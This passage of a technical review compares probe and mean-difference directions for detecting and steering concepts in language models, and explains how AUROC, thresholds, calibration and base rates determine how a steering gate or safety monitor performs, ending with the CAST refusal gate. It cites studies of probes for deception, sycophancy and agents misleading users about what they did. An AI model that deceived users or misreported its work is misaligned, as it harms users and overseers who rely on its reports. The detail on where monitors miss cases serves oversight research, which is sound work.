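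A direction could do well on these measures simply by disturbing the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They defined the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token predictions after 200 neutral sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

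Detection worked best at a k of about τ to 3τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at a k between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

How much this mattered depended on the concept:

- **Truthfulness.** At k = τ, close to the best detector, steering had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. No direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference.
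- **Sentiment.** The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

The sentiment result is partly due to a mismatch in the data. The detectors read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at k = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, similar to its relative effect for truthfulness.

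The broader result was that the best directions for steering are closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection. That finding was more robust, holding in all six combinations after this change and in 59 of 60 across different layers. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all.

Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, but raised the true answer's relative log-probability by 0.56, almost as much as Qwen's did (0.60). Sadeghi and Becker think that most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies in directions unrelated to the concept. Variation along those directions adds noise to every score, but steering along them apparently has little effect.

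They also tried to predict the steering results by assuming that only the part of a push along D changes behaviour. Directions near the best detector had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with D. Steering along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before causing the same side effect, which was too little to make up for the poor alignment. The prediction located the best steering directions in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the push perpendicular to D must also have affected behaviour there.

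The two uses also differed when Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and lost more than the detectors in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this difference comes from the AUROC scale, because an AUROC near 1 falls slowly as the classes become less separated. On the d′ scale, the detectors kept 65% to 79%, and the mean differences lost more in 9 of 12 cases.

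The study has two important limits. Sadeghi and Becker calculated every direction from a formula and did not test trained logistic probes, which can point in a different direction when there are few examples. Equal side effects on neutral sentences also don't guarantee equal disruption of the task. The split was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer, which they used in a separate gating experiment.

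### Logistic probes on three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio trained logistic probes and compared them with mean differences on all three of their behaviours. They also varied the pooling, which is how a detector combines the tokens of a text into one score. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, mean pooling averages the scores of the relevant tokens, and attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token.

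They tested every detector on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data and on examples of a new kind:

- **Deception.** The new examples involved assistants and fictional characters with reasons to lie, rather than plain statements of fact.
- **High-stakes situations.** Training used short synthetic prompts, and the new examples were real conversations of several turns.
- **Sycophancy.** Training used claims about subjects such as cities and companies, and the new examples used arithmetic.

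The table gives the AUROC for the two pooling methods they applied to both kinds of direction:

| Behaviour | Pooling | Mean difference, same kind | Logistic probe, same kind | Mean difference, new kind | Logistic probe, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | mean | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Deception | last token | 0.948 | 0.996 | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| High stakes | mean | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
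| High stakes | last token | 0.885 | 0.968 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy | mean | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 0.825 |
| Sycophancy | last token | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

On examples of the same kind as the training data, the logistic probe always scored higher than the mean difference or within 0.001 of it. On new kinds of examples, it still scored slightly higher with mean pooling, but not with last-token pooling. The largest drop was on deception, where the last-token probe fell from 0.996 to 0.571, not far above chance. A probe can use any feature that separates its training classes, including features that don't carry over to new kinds of examples, and last-token pooling doesn't average those features with evidence from other tokens.

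Logistic probes with attention pooling scored 0.685 for deception, 0.755 for high-stakes and 0.861 for sycophancy on new kinds of examples. None of these was the best score for its behaviour. The study has no mean-difference counterpart to these probes.

The best detector of sycophancy was therefore a mean difference with last-token pooling. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the replies' fixed template, in which a sycophantic answer and a candid one usually differ only near the end, so averaging over the whole reply weakens the signal. They did not check how much the detectors respond to agreement alone, the confound described earlier.

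The main measure of steering was how far it moved the model's answer to whether a transcript showed the behaviour. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that steering moved the answer by the full gap between negative and positive transcripts. At twice the standard strength, the mean difference scored 1.53 on deception examples of the same kind as the training data, compared with 0.56 for the attention probe's direction and 0.13 for the mean-pooled logistic probe's. On the new high-stakes conversations, the scores were 1.34, 0.68 and 0.32, respectively.

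For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction steered best, scoring 0.77 on the arithmetic examples. The mean difference steered erratically, and the mean-pooled probe's direction had almost no effect. This is the reversal mentioned earlier, since the mean difference led in detection.

However, Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, which had detected sycophancy best. They instead used one averaged over whole replies, including the template. So the reversal may come from the pooling rather than from using a mean difference instead of a trained probe.

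The reversal also depends on how one measures behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio had another language model rate the steered model's written replies for sycophancy from 1 to 10. At the standard strength, steering with the mean difference raised the rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42, while the other two directions barely changed it. At the same strength, the yes-or-no measure moved the wrong way, to −0.92. The replies' coherence rating was also only 4.17, compared with 9.21 at half that strength.

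The mean difference also led in steering for the other two behaviours, but on the new deception and high-stakes examples it mainly changed how the model judged a transcript. None of the directions changed the written replies much on those examples. On high-stakes examples of the same kind as the training data, the mean difference at twice the standard strength raised the replies' rating from 4.08 to 7.54, compared with about 5.3 for both logistic directions.

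Each rating averages only 24 replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check the judge against human ratings. They also chose the layers for detection and steering by how well the mean difference performed there, which may have slightly favoured that method.

### When the two detect about equally well

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in detection in *AXBENCH*, a much larger comparison. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they computed a mean difference and trained a linear probe on 144 short texts, half of which expressed the concept. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.940 for the probe, a gap that was not statistically significant.

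Pooling is a possible explanation, since Wu and colleagues combined scores from many tokens while Sadeghi and Becker read only the last one. *AXBENCH* describes a text's score as the maximum over its tokens in one part and as the mean in another. Sadeghi and Becker found that taking the maximum lowered the AUROC of their detectors by 0.04 to 0.10, so pooling can affect detection.

But they let each pooling method use its own best direction from the family, so their comparison doesn't show whether pooling closes the gap between a probe and a mean difference. With mean pooling, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probe did better than the mean difference or matched it. If Wu and colleagues did average the scores, pooling alone doesn't explain why the two methods tied in their results.

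The type of concept probably matters more. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words and used no activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.914, so many of the concepts must have obvious signs in the text. They took the concepts from automatically generated descriptions of model features, which they say often concern individual tokens rather than broader ideas. If a concept already separates the classes this clearly, correcting for the spread can add little.

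Gao and colleagues' results vary by concept in the same way. On a dataset about cities, both the tuned probe and the mean difference reached at least about 98% accuracy at their best layers in all six models. On sarcasm, the tuned probe was more accurate in every model, by 8 points in the smallest (90.9% against 82.7%). On one dataset of factual statements, it was more accurate by 7 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (88.6% against 81.2%).

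The way Wu and colleagues built their data may also have narrowed the gap. They gave every token in a training text the label of the whole text, so the probe learns from many tokens that show no sign of the concept. Unlike the training set, the test set includes difficult negative examples, in which a related word appears with another meaning, so fitting the training data closely may help the probe little on the test. The 144 texts may also be too few to estimate the within-class covariance well. Wu and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

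How well a mean difference detects a condition also depends on the model. It detects poorly when much of its length lies along directions where the activations vary widely for unrelated reasons, as seems to happen in the layer of Gemma-3-12B that Sadeghi and Becker used. Wu and colleagues got high scores with the mean difference, which suggests that this was much less of a problem in the Gemma 2 models, at least for the concepts and token scores they used.

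Although the two methods tied in detection, the mean difference steered the model better than the probe's direction did. Another language model rated the steered answers for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The mean difference averaged 0.239 and the probe's direction 0.098. Both were well below the 0.894 scored by prompting the model to include the concept.

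Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of picking features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of candidate features. When they picked the feature that best detected each concept in the training data, instead of relying on the features' existing descriptions, the average AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

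A single direction can both detect a concept and steer toward it reasonably well if it is trained for both. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write text that expresses it. Its detection AUROC of 0.938 was not significantly different from those of the mean difference and the probe, and its steering score of 0.543 was more than twice that of the mean difference.

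## What do accuracy and AUROC say about how a gate will perform?

AUROC measures how well a score ranks examples across all thresholds, but a gate uses only one. Most comparisons between probes and mean differences use AUROC, so they show which score ranks examples better but not how many prompts a gate would rightly or wrongly steer.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A gate that may wrongly steer at most 1% of harmless prompts uses only the part of the curve between 0% and 1%, which contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC.

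Two gates with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts score above every harmful one and the rest score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but a gate limited to 1% false positives catches no harmful prompts. Now suppose 5% of harmful prompts score below every harmless one and the rest score above them all. The AUROC is again 0.95, but this gate can catch 95% of harmful prompts with no false positives.

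Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC partly because ranking is what matters for monitoring. That makes sense if people review flagged conversations from the top of a list down. But a gate changes the output whenever a score is above the threshold, without anyone reviewing it first.

### Why a threshold of zero fails for a raw projection

Raw projections onto a mean difference usually have an offset, so a threshold of zero can fail even when the ranking is perfect. The mean difference (2, 0, 0) from the three example pairs gives scores of 6, 8 and 4 to the activations with the behaviour, and 2 to each activation without it. The AUROC is 1, but all six scores are positive, so a gate with a threshold of zero fires every time and has an accuracy of 50%.

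The size of the offset depends on the average activations of the two classes, μ₊ and μ₋. With D = μ₊ − μ₋, the score halfway between the classes is

D·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 = (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)/2

This is zero only if the two averages have the same length, which the method doesn't ensure. In the example it is 4. Moving the threshold to 4 raises the accuracy to 5/6, since the positive example that scores exactly 4 still doesn't trigger the gate. A threshold of 3 classifies all six examples correctly, because the negative scores are close together and the positive ones are spread out.

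Some detectors based on class averages do have a meaningful zero. Latent Guard, a monitor for harmful requests, measures how similar an activation is to the average harmful one, subtracts its similarity to the average harmless one, and averages the result over all layers. It flags a prompt if the final score is at least zero. But a score of zero doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate.

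That makes it hard to compare monitors fairly at their default thresholds, because a monitor can catch more simply by flagging more. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model itself refused. Monitors that read the activation just before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. (Part of that gain came from refusals that the researchers' keyword matching had missed.)

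The threshold in an accuracy table isn't always chosen the same way for every method. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for probes and, for the other methods, the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Differences in accuracy between probes and the other methods then partly reflect how the thresholds were chosen.

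### From AUROC to a detection rate

To turn an AUROC into a detection rate, we need to assume something about how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of prompts that don't need steering are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of prompts that do need it are normal with mean d′ and the same standard deviation. The earlier formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) then gives

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

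where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645 and d′ is about 2.33, so the averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart.

For a false positive rate f, the threshold t and the true positive rate are

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − f)  and  TPR = Φ(d′ − t)

At a false positive rate of 1%, t is also about 2.33, so the threshold falls on the average score of the prompts that need steering, and the gate catches 50% of them. With an AUROC of 0.98, d′ is 2.90 and the gate catches Φ(0.58), or about 72%.

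| AUROC | d′ | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 10% | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 22% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 43% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 58% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

Catching 90% of positives at a false positive rate of 1% requires an AUROC of about 0.995, so small differences near the top of the AUROC scale can greatly affect how well a gate performs.

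These figures assume that the positive and negative scores have equal spread. At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to catching 75% of positives if their scores have twice the standard deviation of the negative ones, but only about 16% if they have half.

### When few prompts need steering

The number of wrong firings also depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that need steering. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts need it, a gate with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1% fires correctly on 50 of those 100 and wrongly on 99 of the other 9,900, so about a third of its firings are correct. With an AUROC of 0.98 and the same false positive rate, it fires correctly on 72 and wrongly on 99, so about 42% are correct.

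If half the prompts needed steering, the first gate would fire correctly 2,500 times and wrongly 50 times, so 98% of its firings would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on balanced data like this, so their results can make a gate look far more selective than it would be in use.

Accuracy is even less informative when few prompts need steering. The gate with an AUROC of 0.95 is correct on 9,851 of the 10,000 prompts. Its accuracy of 98.5% is lower than the 99% accuracy of a gate that never fires.

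### Weighing benefits against harm

Suppose each correct firing brings an average benefit b, and each wrong one does an average harm c. The benefit b already allows for the times when steering fails to change the behaviour. If a share π of N prompts needs steering, the net value compared with never steering is

V = N[π · b · TPR − (1 − π) · c · FPR]

For the gate with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%, V = 50b − 99c. If c = b/10, the gate gains about 40b. If c = b, it loses 49b. The last row of the table shows the same gate with a stricter threshold.

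| Policy | Correct firings | Wrong firings | Net value if c = b/10 | Net value if c = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer everything | 100 | 9,900 | −890b | −9,800b |
| AUROC 0.95, 1% false positives | 50 | 99 | +40b | −49b |
| AUROC 0.98, 1% false positives | 72 | 99 | +62b | −27b |
| AUROC 0.95, 0.085% false positives | 21 | 8 | +20b | +12b |

Steering every prompt does worst in both cases because few of the prompts need it. It would beat the gate in the third row only if c were below about b/196, meaning that unnecessary steering did almost no harm.

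To find the best threshold, consider a prompt with a probability p of needing steering, given its score. Firing on it has an expected benefit of pb and an expected harm of (1 − p)c, so it pays to fire when

p > c/(b + c)

The gate should fire when p is above 1/2 if c = b, and when p is above 1/11 if c = b/10. A probe's usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore assumes that the benefit and harm are equal and that the probabilities are accurate.

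For the two normal distributions, the best threshold on the score itself is

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[c(1 − π)/(bπ)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second raises the threshold when wrong firings do more harm or fewer prompts need steering. With an AUROC of 0.95, π = 0.01 and c = b, this gives t = 3.14, the stricter threshold in the table. So the loss of 49b came from a poor choice of threshold, and the same score can produce a net gain with a better one. However, that gain depends on having only eight false positives among the 9,900 prompts that don't need steering, so it would disappear if real scores had somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

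If c = b/10, the best threshold is 2.15 and the gain is about 41b, barely more than the gain at a false positive rate of 1%. A threshold at the midpoint would cause about 1,212 wrong firings and a net loss of about 33b.

Estimating b and c requires running the intervention. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, do this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps. A second model predicts when an agent will fail and interrupts it, rather than steering its activations. They measure the share r of failing tasks that the interruptions rescue and the share d of successful tasks that they spoil. Interrupting improves the overall success rate if the agent's failure rate without help is above d/(r + d), which has the same form as the threshold for p. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the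 failure rate had to exceed 82%. It was about 89%, so the formula predicted a small gain, and interrupting did produce one.

### Setting a threshold from data

Researchers can set a threshold without assuming that scores are normally distributed, by scoring a set of examples that need no steering and choosing a percentile of those scores. Sadeghi and Becker did this for a gate that steers a model towards saying it doesn't know. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on questions the model had answered correctly, so that about 10% of such questions would trigger the gate.

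Steering Llama on every question made it abstain on 44% more of its uncertain wrong answers and 7% more of the questions it had answered correctly. The gate kept 65% of the increase on wrong answers and reduced the increase on correct ones to 2%. Whether the gate is an improvement depends on how bad it is to lose a correct answer compared with leaving a wrong one in place.

A strict threshold requires many negative examples, and Gao (2026) calculates how many in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. (This is a different Gao from the first author of *RAPTOR*.) If we set the threshold at the highest score among m independent negative examples, the chance that the true false positive rate is above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% when m reaches 59. The same calculation for a false positive rate of 1% requires 299 examples. In one of Gao's four experiments, the activation probe had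 an AUROC of 0.874, but the threshold could be set using only 23 independent negative examples, too few to support even a 10% limit on the false positive rate.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also describes a weaker guarantee, which limits the false positive rate only on average over possible sets of calibration data. For a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 safe examples, none of which may trigger the monitor. Both guarantees assume that the prompts in deployment resemble those used to set the threshold.

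### Errors add up over the tokens of an answer

A gate that checks every token has many chances to fire wrongly. If it has a 1% false positive rate on each of 200 independent tokens, the chance of at least one wrong firing is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To keep that chance at 1% for the whole answer, the false positive rate per token would have to be about 0.005%, or one token in 20,000.

Neighbouring activations draw on much of the same text, so the gate's decisions on real tokens are not independent. If the gate made the same decision throughout each block of 20 tokens, the answer would contain ten independent decisions, and the chance of at least one wrong firing would drop to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If all 200 decisions were identical, the chance would be 1%. Gao points out that for n decisions, each with false positive rate f, the chance lies between f and the smaller of nf and 1.

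Correlation between errors changes how wrong firings are spread across answers, but not their average number. If the gate wrongly fires on 1% of tokens, a harmless answer of 200 tokens contains two wrong firings on average. If the errors are independent, most answers contain one or two wrongly steered tokens, whereas if they are perfectly correlated, 99% of answers contain none and the remaining 1% are steered at every token. Perfect correlation may be worse for the answers that are steered, because displacements can add up over a long text.

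The effect of a wrong firing also depends on how long the gate stays on. If the gate decides again at every token, a wrong firing directly affects only one token, though that token may change what the model writes next. If the gate stays on after its first firing, a wrong firing steers the rest of the answer, so the 87% figure matters much more.

Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole answers, so they don't have to estimate the correlation. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as any step crosses a single fixed threshold, which they choose to limit the share of safe answers that trigger an alarm. A per-token gate could use the same procedure. But if one wrongly steered token does little harm, it is probably better to limit the share of tokens wrongly steered.

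### Why a soft gate needs calibration

A probe's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the prompts that a probe gives a probability of 0.8 should need steering. Calibration matters for a soft gate such as DSAS, which uses the probability directly as the factor g. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose two prompts have scores of 1 and −1. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the soft gate applies 73% and 27% of the full steering strength. Tripling both scores changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The prompts stay in the same order, and a hard gate with its threshold at 0 would make the same decisions, but the soft gate now steers the first prompt harder and barely steers the second.

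A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. Suppose a probe is calibrated on balanced data and then used where only 1% of prompts need steering. On the balanced data, a predicted probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only the base rate has changed, the odds become 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. If we know the new base rate, we can correct this by subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from the score.

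Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group examples by predicted probability, find the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every score by a constant fitted to held-out data before applying the sigmoid. Vasudev and colleagues used it to reduce their failure predictor's calibration error from 0.245 to 0.136 for one agent and from 0.355 to 0.150 for another.

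A predictor with a higher AUROC can still be worse calibrated and miss more cases at a given false-positive rate. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares ways of predicting which groups of physics questions will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The predictor that combined activations with other features had the highest AUROC but also the highest calibration error, 0.171 compared with 0.091 for a baseline that used the model's output entropy. With both thresholds set to flag 10% of the groups that don't expose this reliance, the combined predictor missed 71.4% of the groups that do, while the baseline missed 64.3%.

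Even a perfectly calibrated probability isn't necessarily the best steering strength. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to g, the expected value of steering is g[pb − (1 − p)c], which is highest at either g = 0 or g = 1. The best gate is then a hard one. A soft gate makes sense if harm grows faster than benefit. If harm grows with g², for instance, the best choice is

g = pb / [2(1 − p)c]

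up to a maximum of 1. This formula still needs an accurate p, but g equals p only in special cases.

### Published recall at low false positive rates

Some papers on probes report recall (the true positive rate) at a fixed low false positive rate, but for others only the AUROC is easy to compare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to Bajwa and Poesio, it reached an AUROC of 0.964 on scenarios where the model plays a character with a reason to lie. That figure doesn't determine how many lies a gate would catch at a false positive rate of 1%. The number caught also depends on whether the threshold is set using honest replies to the same scenarios or unrelated conversations, which may be easier to tell apart from lies.

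Three other papers provide enough information to compare measured recall with the recall that the equal-spread normal model predicts from AUROC:

- McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences.
- Gao tested activation probes on the same kind of high-stakes inputs, and on predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request.
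- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to recognise when an agent misleads its user about what it has done.

| Probe | AUROC | False positive rate | Measured recall | Recall predicted from AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, high stakes | 0.916 | 1% | 43% | 35% |
| Gao, high stakes | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 47% |
| Gao, future refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 52% |
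| Zhang and colleagues, misleading reports | 0.979 | 2% | 57% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues, misleading reports | 0.979 | 1% | 19% | 71% |

Gao's high-stakes result is very close to the worked example with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe with the highest AUROC has the lowest recall at a 1% false positive rate, less than a third of what the normal model predicts. Part of that gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues measure false positives per turn but recall per complete task, and score a task by its highest-scoring token. McKenzie and colleagues average their figures over several datasets, so the normal model needn't fit them exactly either.

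Gao's thresholds were set to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, with a safety margin because calibration data was limited. The actual rates on the test data were only 1.0% and 1.8%, and the margin reduced recall. With a 10% limit, the high-stakes probe had 65% recall and an actual false positive rate of 2.0%.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe with 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate shouldn't work alone where false positives directly affect users. This applies to a steering gate, because its mistakes change the answer immediately. They suggest using probes as a first filter, with a false positive rate of around 20% to 40%, followed by a check that uses more compute. The best language model they tested as a monitor had 55% recall at a 1% false positive rate, so the task is also difficult for detectors that use much more compute.

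Differences between probes can also be larger at low false positive rates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary probes with ones transferred from other models. Recall at a 10% false positive rate ranks them in the same order as AUROC, but with larger gaps. On a dataset of harmful content, for example, recall was 86.0% for the ordinary probe and 55.4% for the basic transferred one.

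A detector with a higher AUROC can be the worse gate. When Gao trained the refusal detector specifically to do well at low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the false positive limit set at 10%, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test run after the results were known, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

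A paper that proposes a gate needs to report how it performs under strict false positive limits, but not every study does. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUROC and recall at a cut-off of 0.5 and leaves strict limits to later work, because it studies how models represent different kinds of lie.

### What a gating paper should report

Gao proposes a checklist for monitors that raise alarms. It covers what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case, and how the researchers set the threshold. A steering gate also acts on its decisions, so the effects of steering need to be on the list. A useful report would include:

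- the true and false positive rates at the threshold the gate actually uses, with the number of independent examples behind each (zero false positives in 75 cases, for instance, is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%);
- recall at one or two fixed low false positive rates, such as 1% and 5%, so that readers can compare detectors whose default thresholds differ;
- the rule and data that set the threshold, kept separate from the test data;
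- the share of test prompts that need steering, and the share the researchers expect in use;
- for a per-token gate, both the share of tokens wrongly steered and the share of harmless answers with at least one wrong firing;
- for a soft gate, the calibration error and the distribution of g on prompts that do and don't need steering;
- the measured benefit of correct firings and harm of wrong ones, which together give the net value for any base rate;
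- results at the same steering strength for no steering, steering everything, and a gate that fires at random equally often;
- a detector that reads only the text, compared at the same false positive rate, to show whether the activations add anything.

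## How does a gate turn a score into a decision to steer?

A gate's rule can be as simple as one threshold that turns steering on for a whole answer, or it can set a different steering strength for each token. CAST, which uses separate vectors for detection and steering, has one of the simpler rules.

### CAST's condition vector

To build a condition vector for harmfulness, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and matched each one with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. At every layer, they averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component as that layer's condition vector c.

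Because this analysis uses the activations themselves rather than the differences between pairs, it finds the direction between harmful and harmless prompts only if the gap between the classes outweighs the other variation. In the earlier two-number example, the mean difference D is (2, 1) and the within-class variances are 4 and 0.25. With equal numbers in each class, the covariance of all the activations together is

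T = S + DDᵀ/4

which has 5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its first principal component is about (0.99, 0.11), which mostly follows the noisy first number. As a detector it has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.94 for the Fisher discriminant.

CAST's harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, which probably widens the gap between the two sets and makes the component more likely to capture it. But the gap may partly reflect style. One harmful prompt asks for insults to use at a family dinner, while a harmless one asks which continent Tunisia is in. The test prompts come from the same two sources, so a gate that detected style instead of harm would still do well on them.

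### Why the score has no sign

CAST scores an activation h by the cosine similarity between h and its own projection onto c. If c has length 1, the projection is (c·h)c, and the score is

h·(c·h)c / (‖h‖ |c·h|) = |c·h| / ‖h‖

This score is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. It measures how closely the activation aligns with the line through c, regardless of which way it points along the line. For example, if c is (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6.

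Because the score has no sign, c and −c give the same result, and nobody needs to check which way the principal component points. But the gate can't separate two classes whose cosines with c are equal in size and opposite in sign. If harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.05 with c and harmless ones −0.05, they would all score 0.05. The score separates the classes when one is closer to perpendicular to c than the other. Raw projections often have an offset that puts both classes on the same side of zero, and then taking the absolute value loses no information.

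Either class can be the one closer to perpendicular, so CAST also has to learn whether to fire above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the gate fires when the score is below 0.048, because harmful prompts align less with the harmfulness vector than harmless ones do. The gate fires above the threshold in four of the seven models in the main test and below it in the other three.

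In practice, Lee and colleagues apply the tanh function to each number in the projection before computing the cosine, which they say makes the behaviour more predictable. Tanh barely changes numbers near zero and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), an activation and its negative still have the same score.

Tanh does separate some activations that would otherwise tie. Suppose c is (0.6, 0.8). The activations (−1, 7) and (−7, −1) have projections of (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so without tanh they both score 0.71. Tanh turns the projections into roughly (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the scores become 0.60 and 0.80. But this difference depends on the part of each activation that is perpendicular to c, so it doesn't reliably indicate whether the activation's component along c is positive or negative. The ordinary cosine between h and c would keep that sign.

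### How the grid search sets the threshold

CAST's grid search runs on the labelled prompts that produced c and keeps the combination of settings with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, FP the number of harmless ones on which it fires, and FN the number of harmful ones it misses. For the six prompts in the first section's table, a threshold of 0 gives three true positives and one false positive, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. A threshold of 1 gives two true positives and one false negative, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. Accuracy is the same at both thresholds, but F1 is higher at 0, where the gate catches every harmful prompt and also fires on one harmless prompt.

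F1 counts a miss and a wrong firing as equally bad, and half of the prompts in this search are harmful. The resulting threshold may therefore be too loose for a service where harmful requests are rare.

The thresholds also differ greatly between models, so anyone using CAST on a new model has to repeat the search. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness gate fires above 0.558, while the other models' thresholds are all below 0.14. Such small values are normal for cosines in high-dimensional spaces. Hermes 2 Pro's activations have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Hermes 2 Pro's threshold of 0.048 is only three times that.

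The model checks the condition once, while it processes the prompt. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check happens at layer 7 and steering happens at layers 15 and 17 to 24, so the decision is ready before the activation reaches the steering layers.

### How well CAST's gate worked

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the gate. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused, first without steering, then with the refusal vector always on, and finally with the gate:

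| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
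| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate kept most of the gain on harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5 to 12 out of 500.

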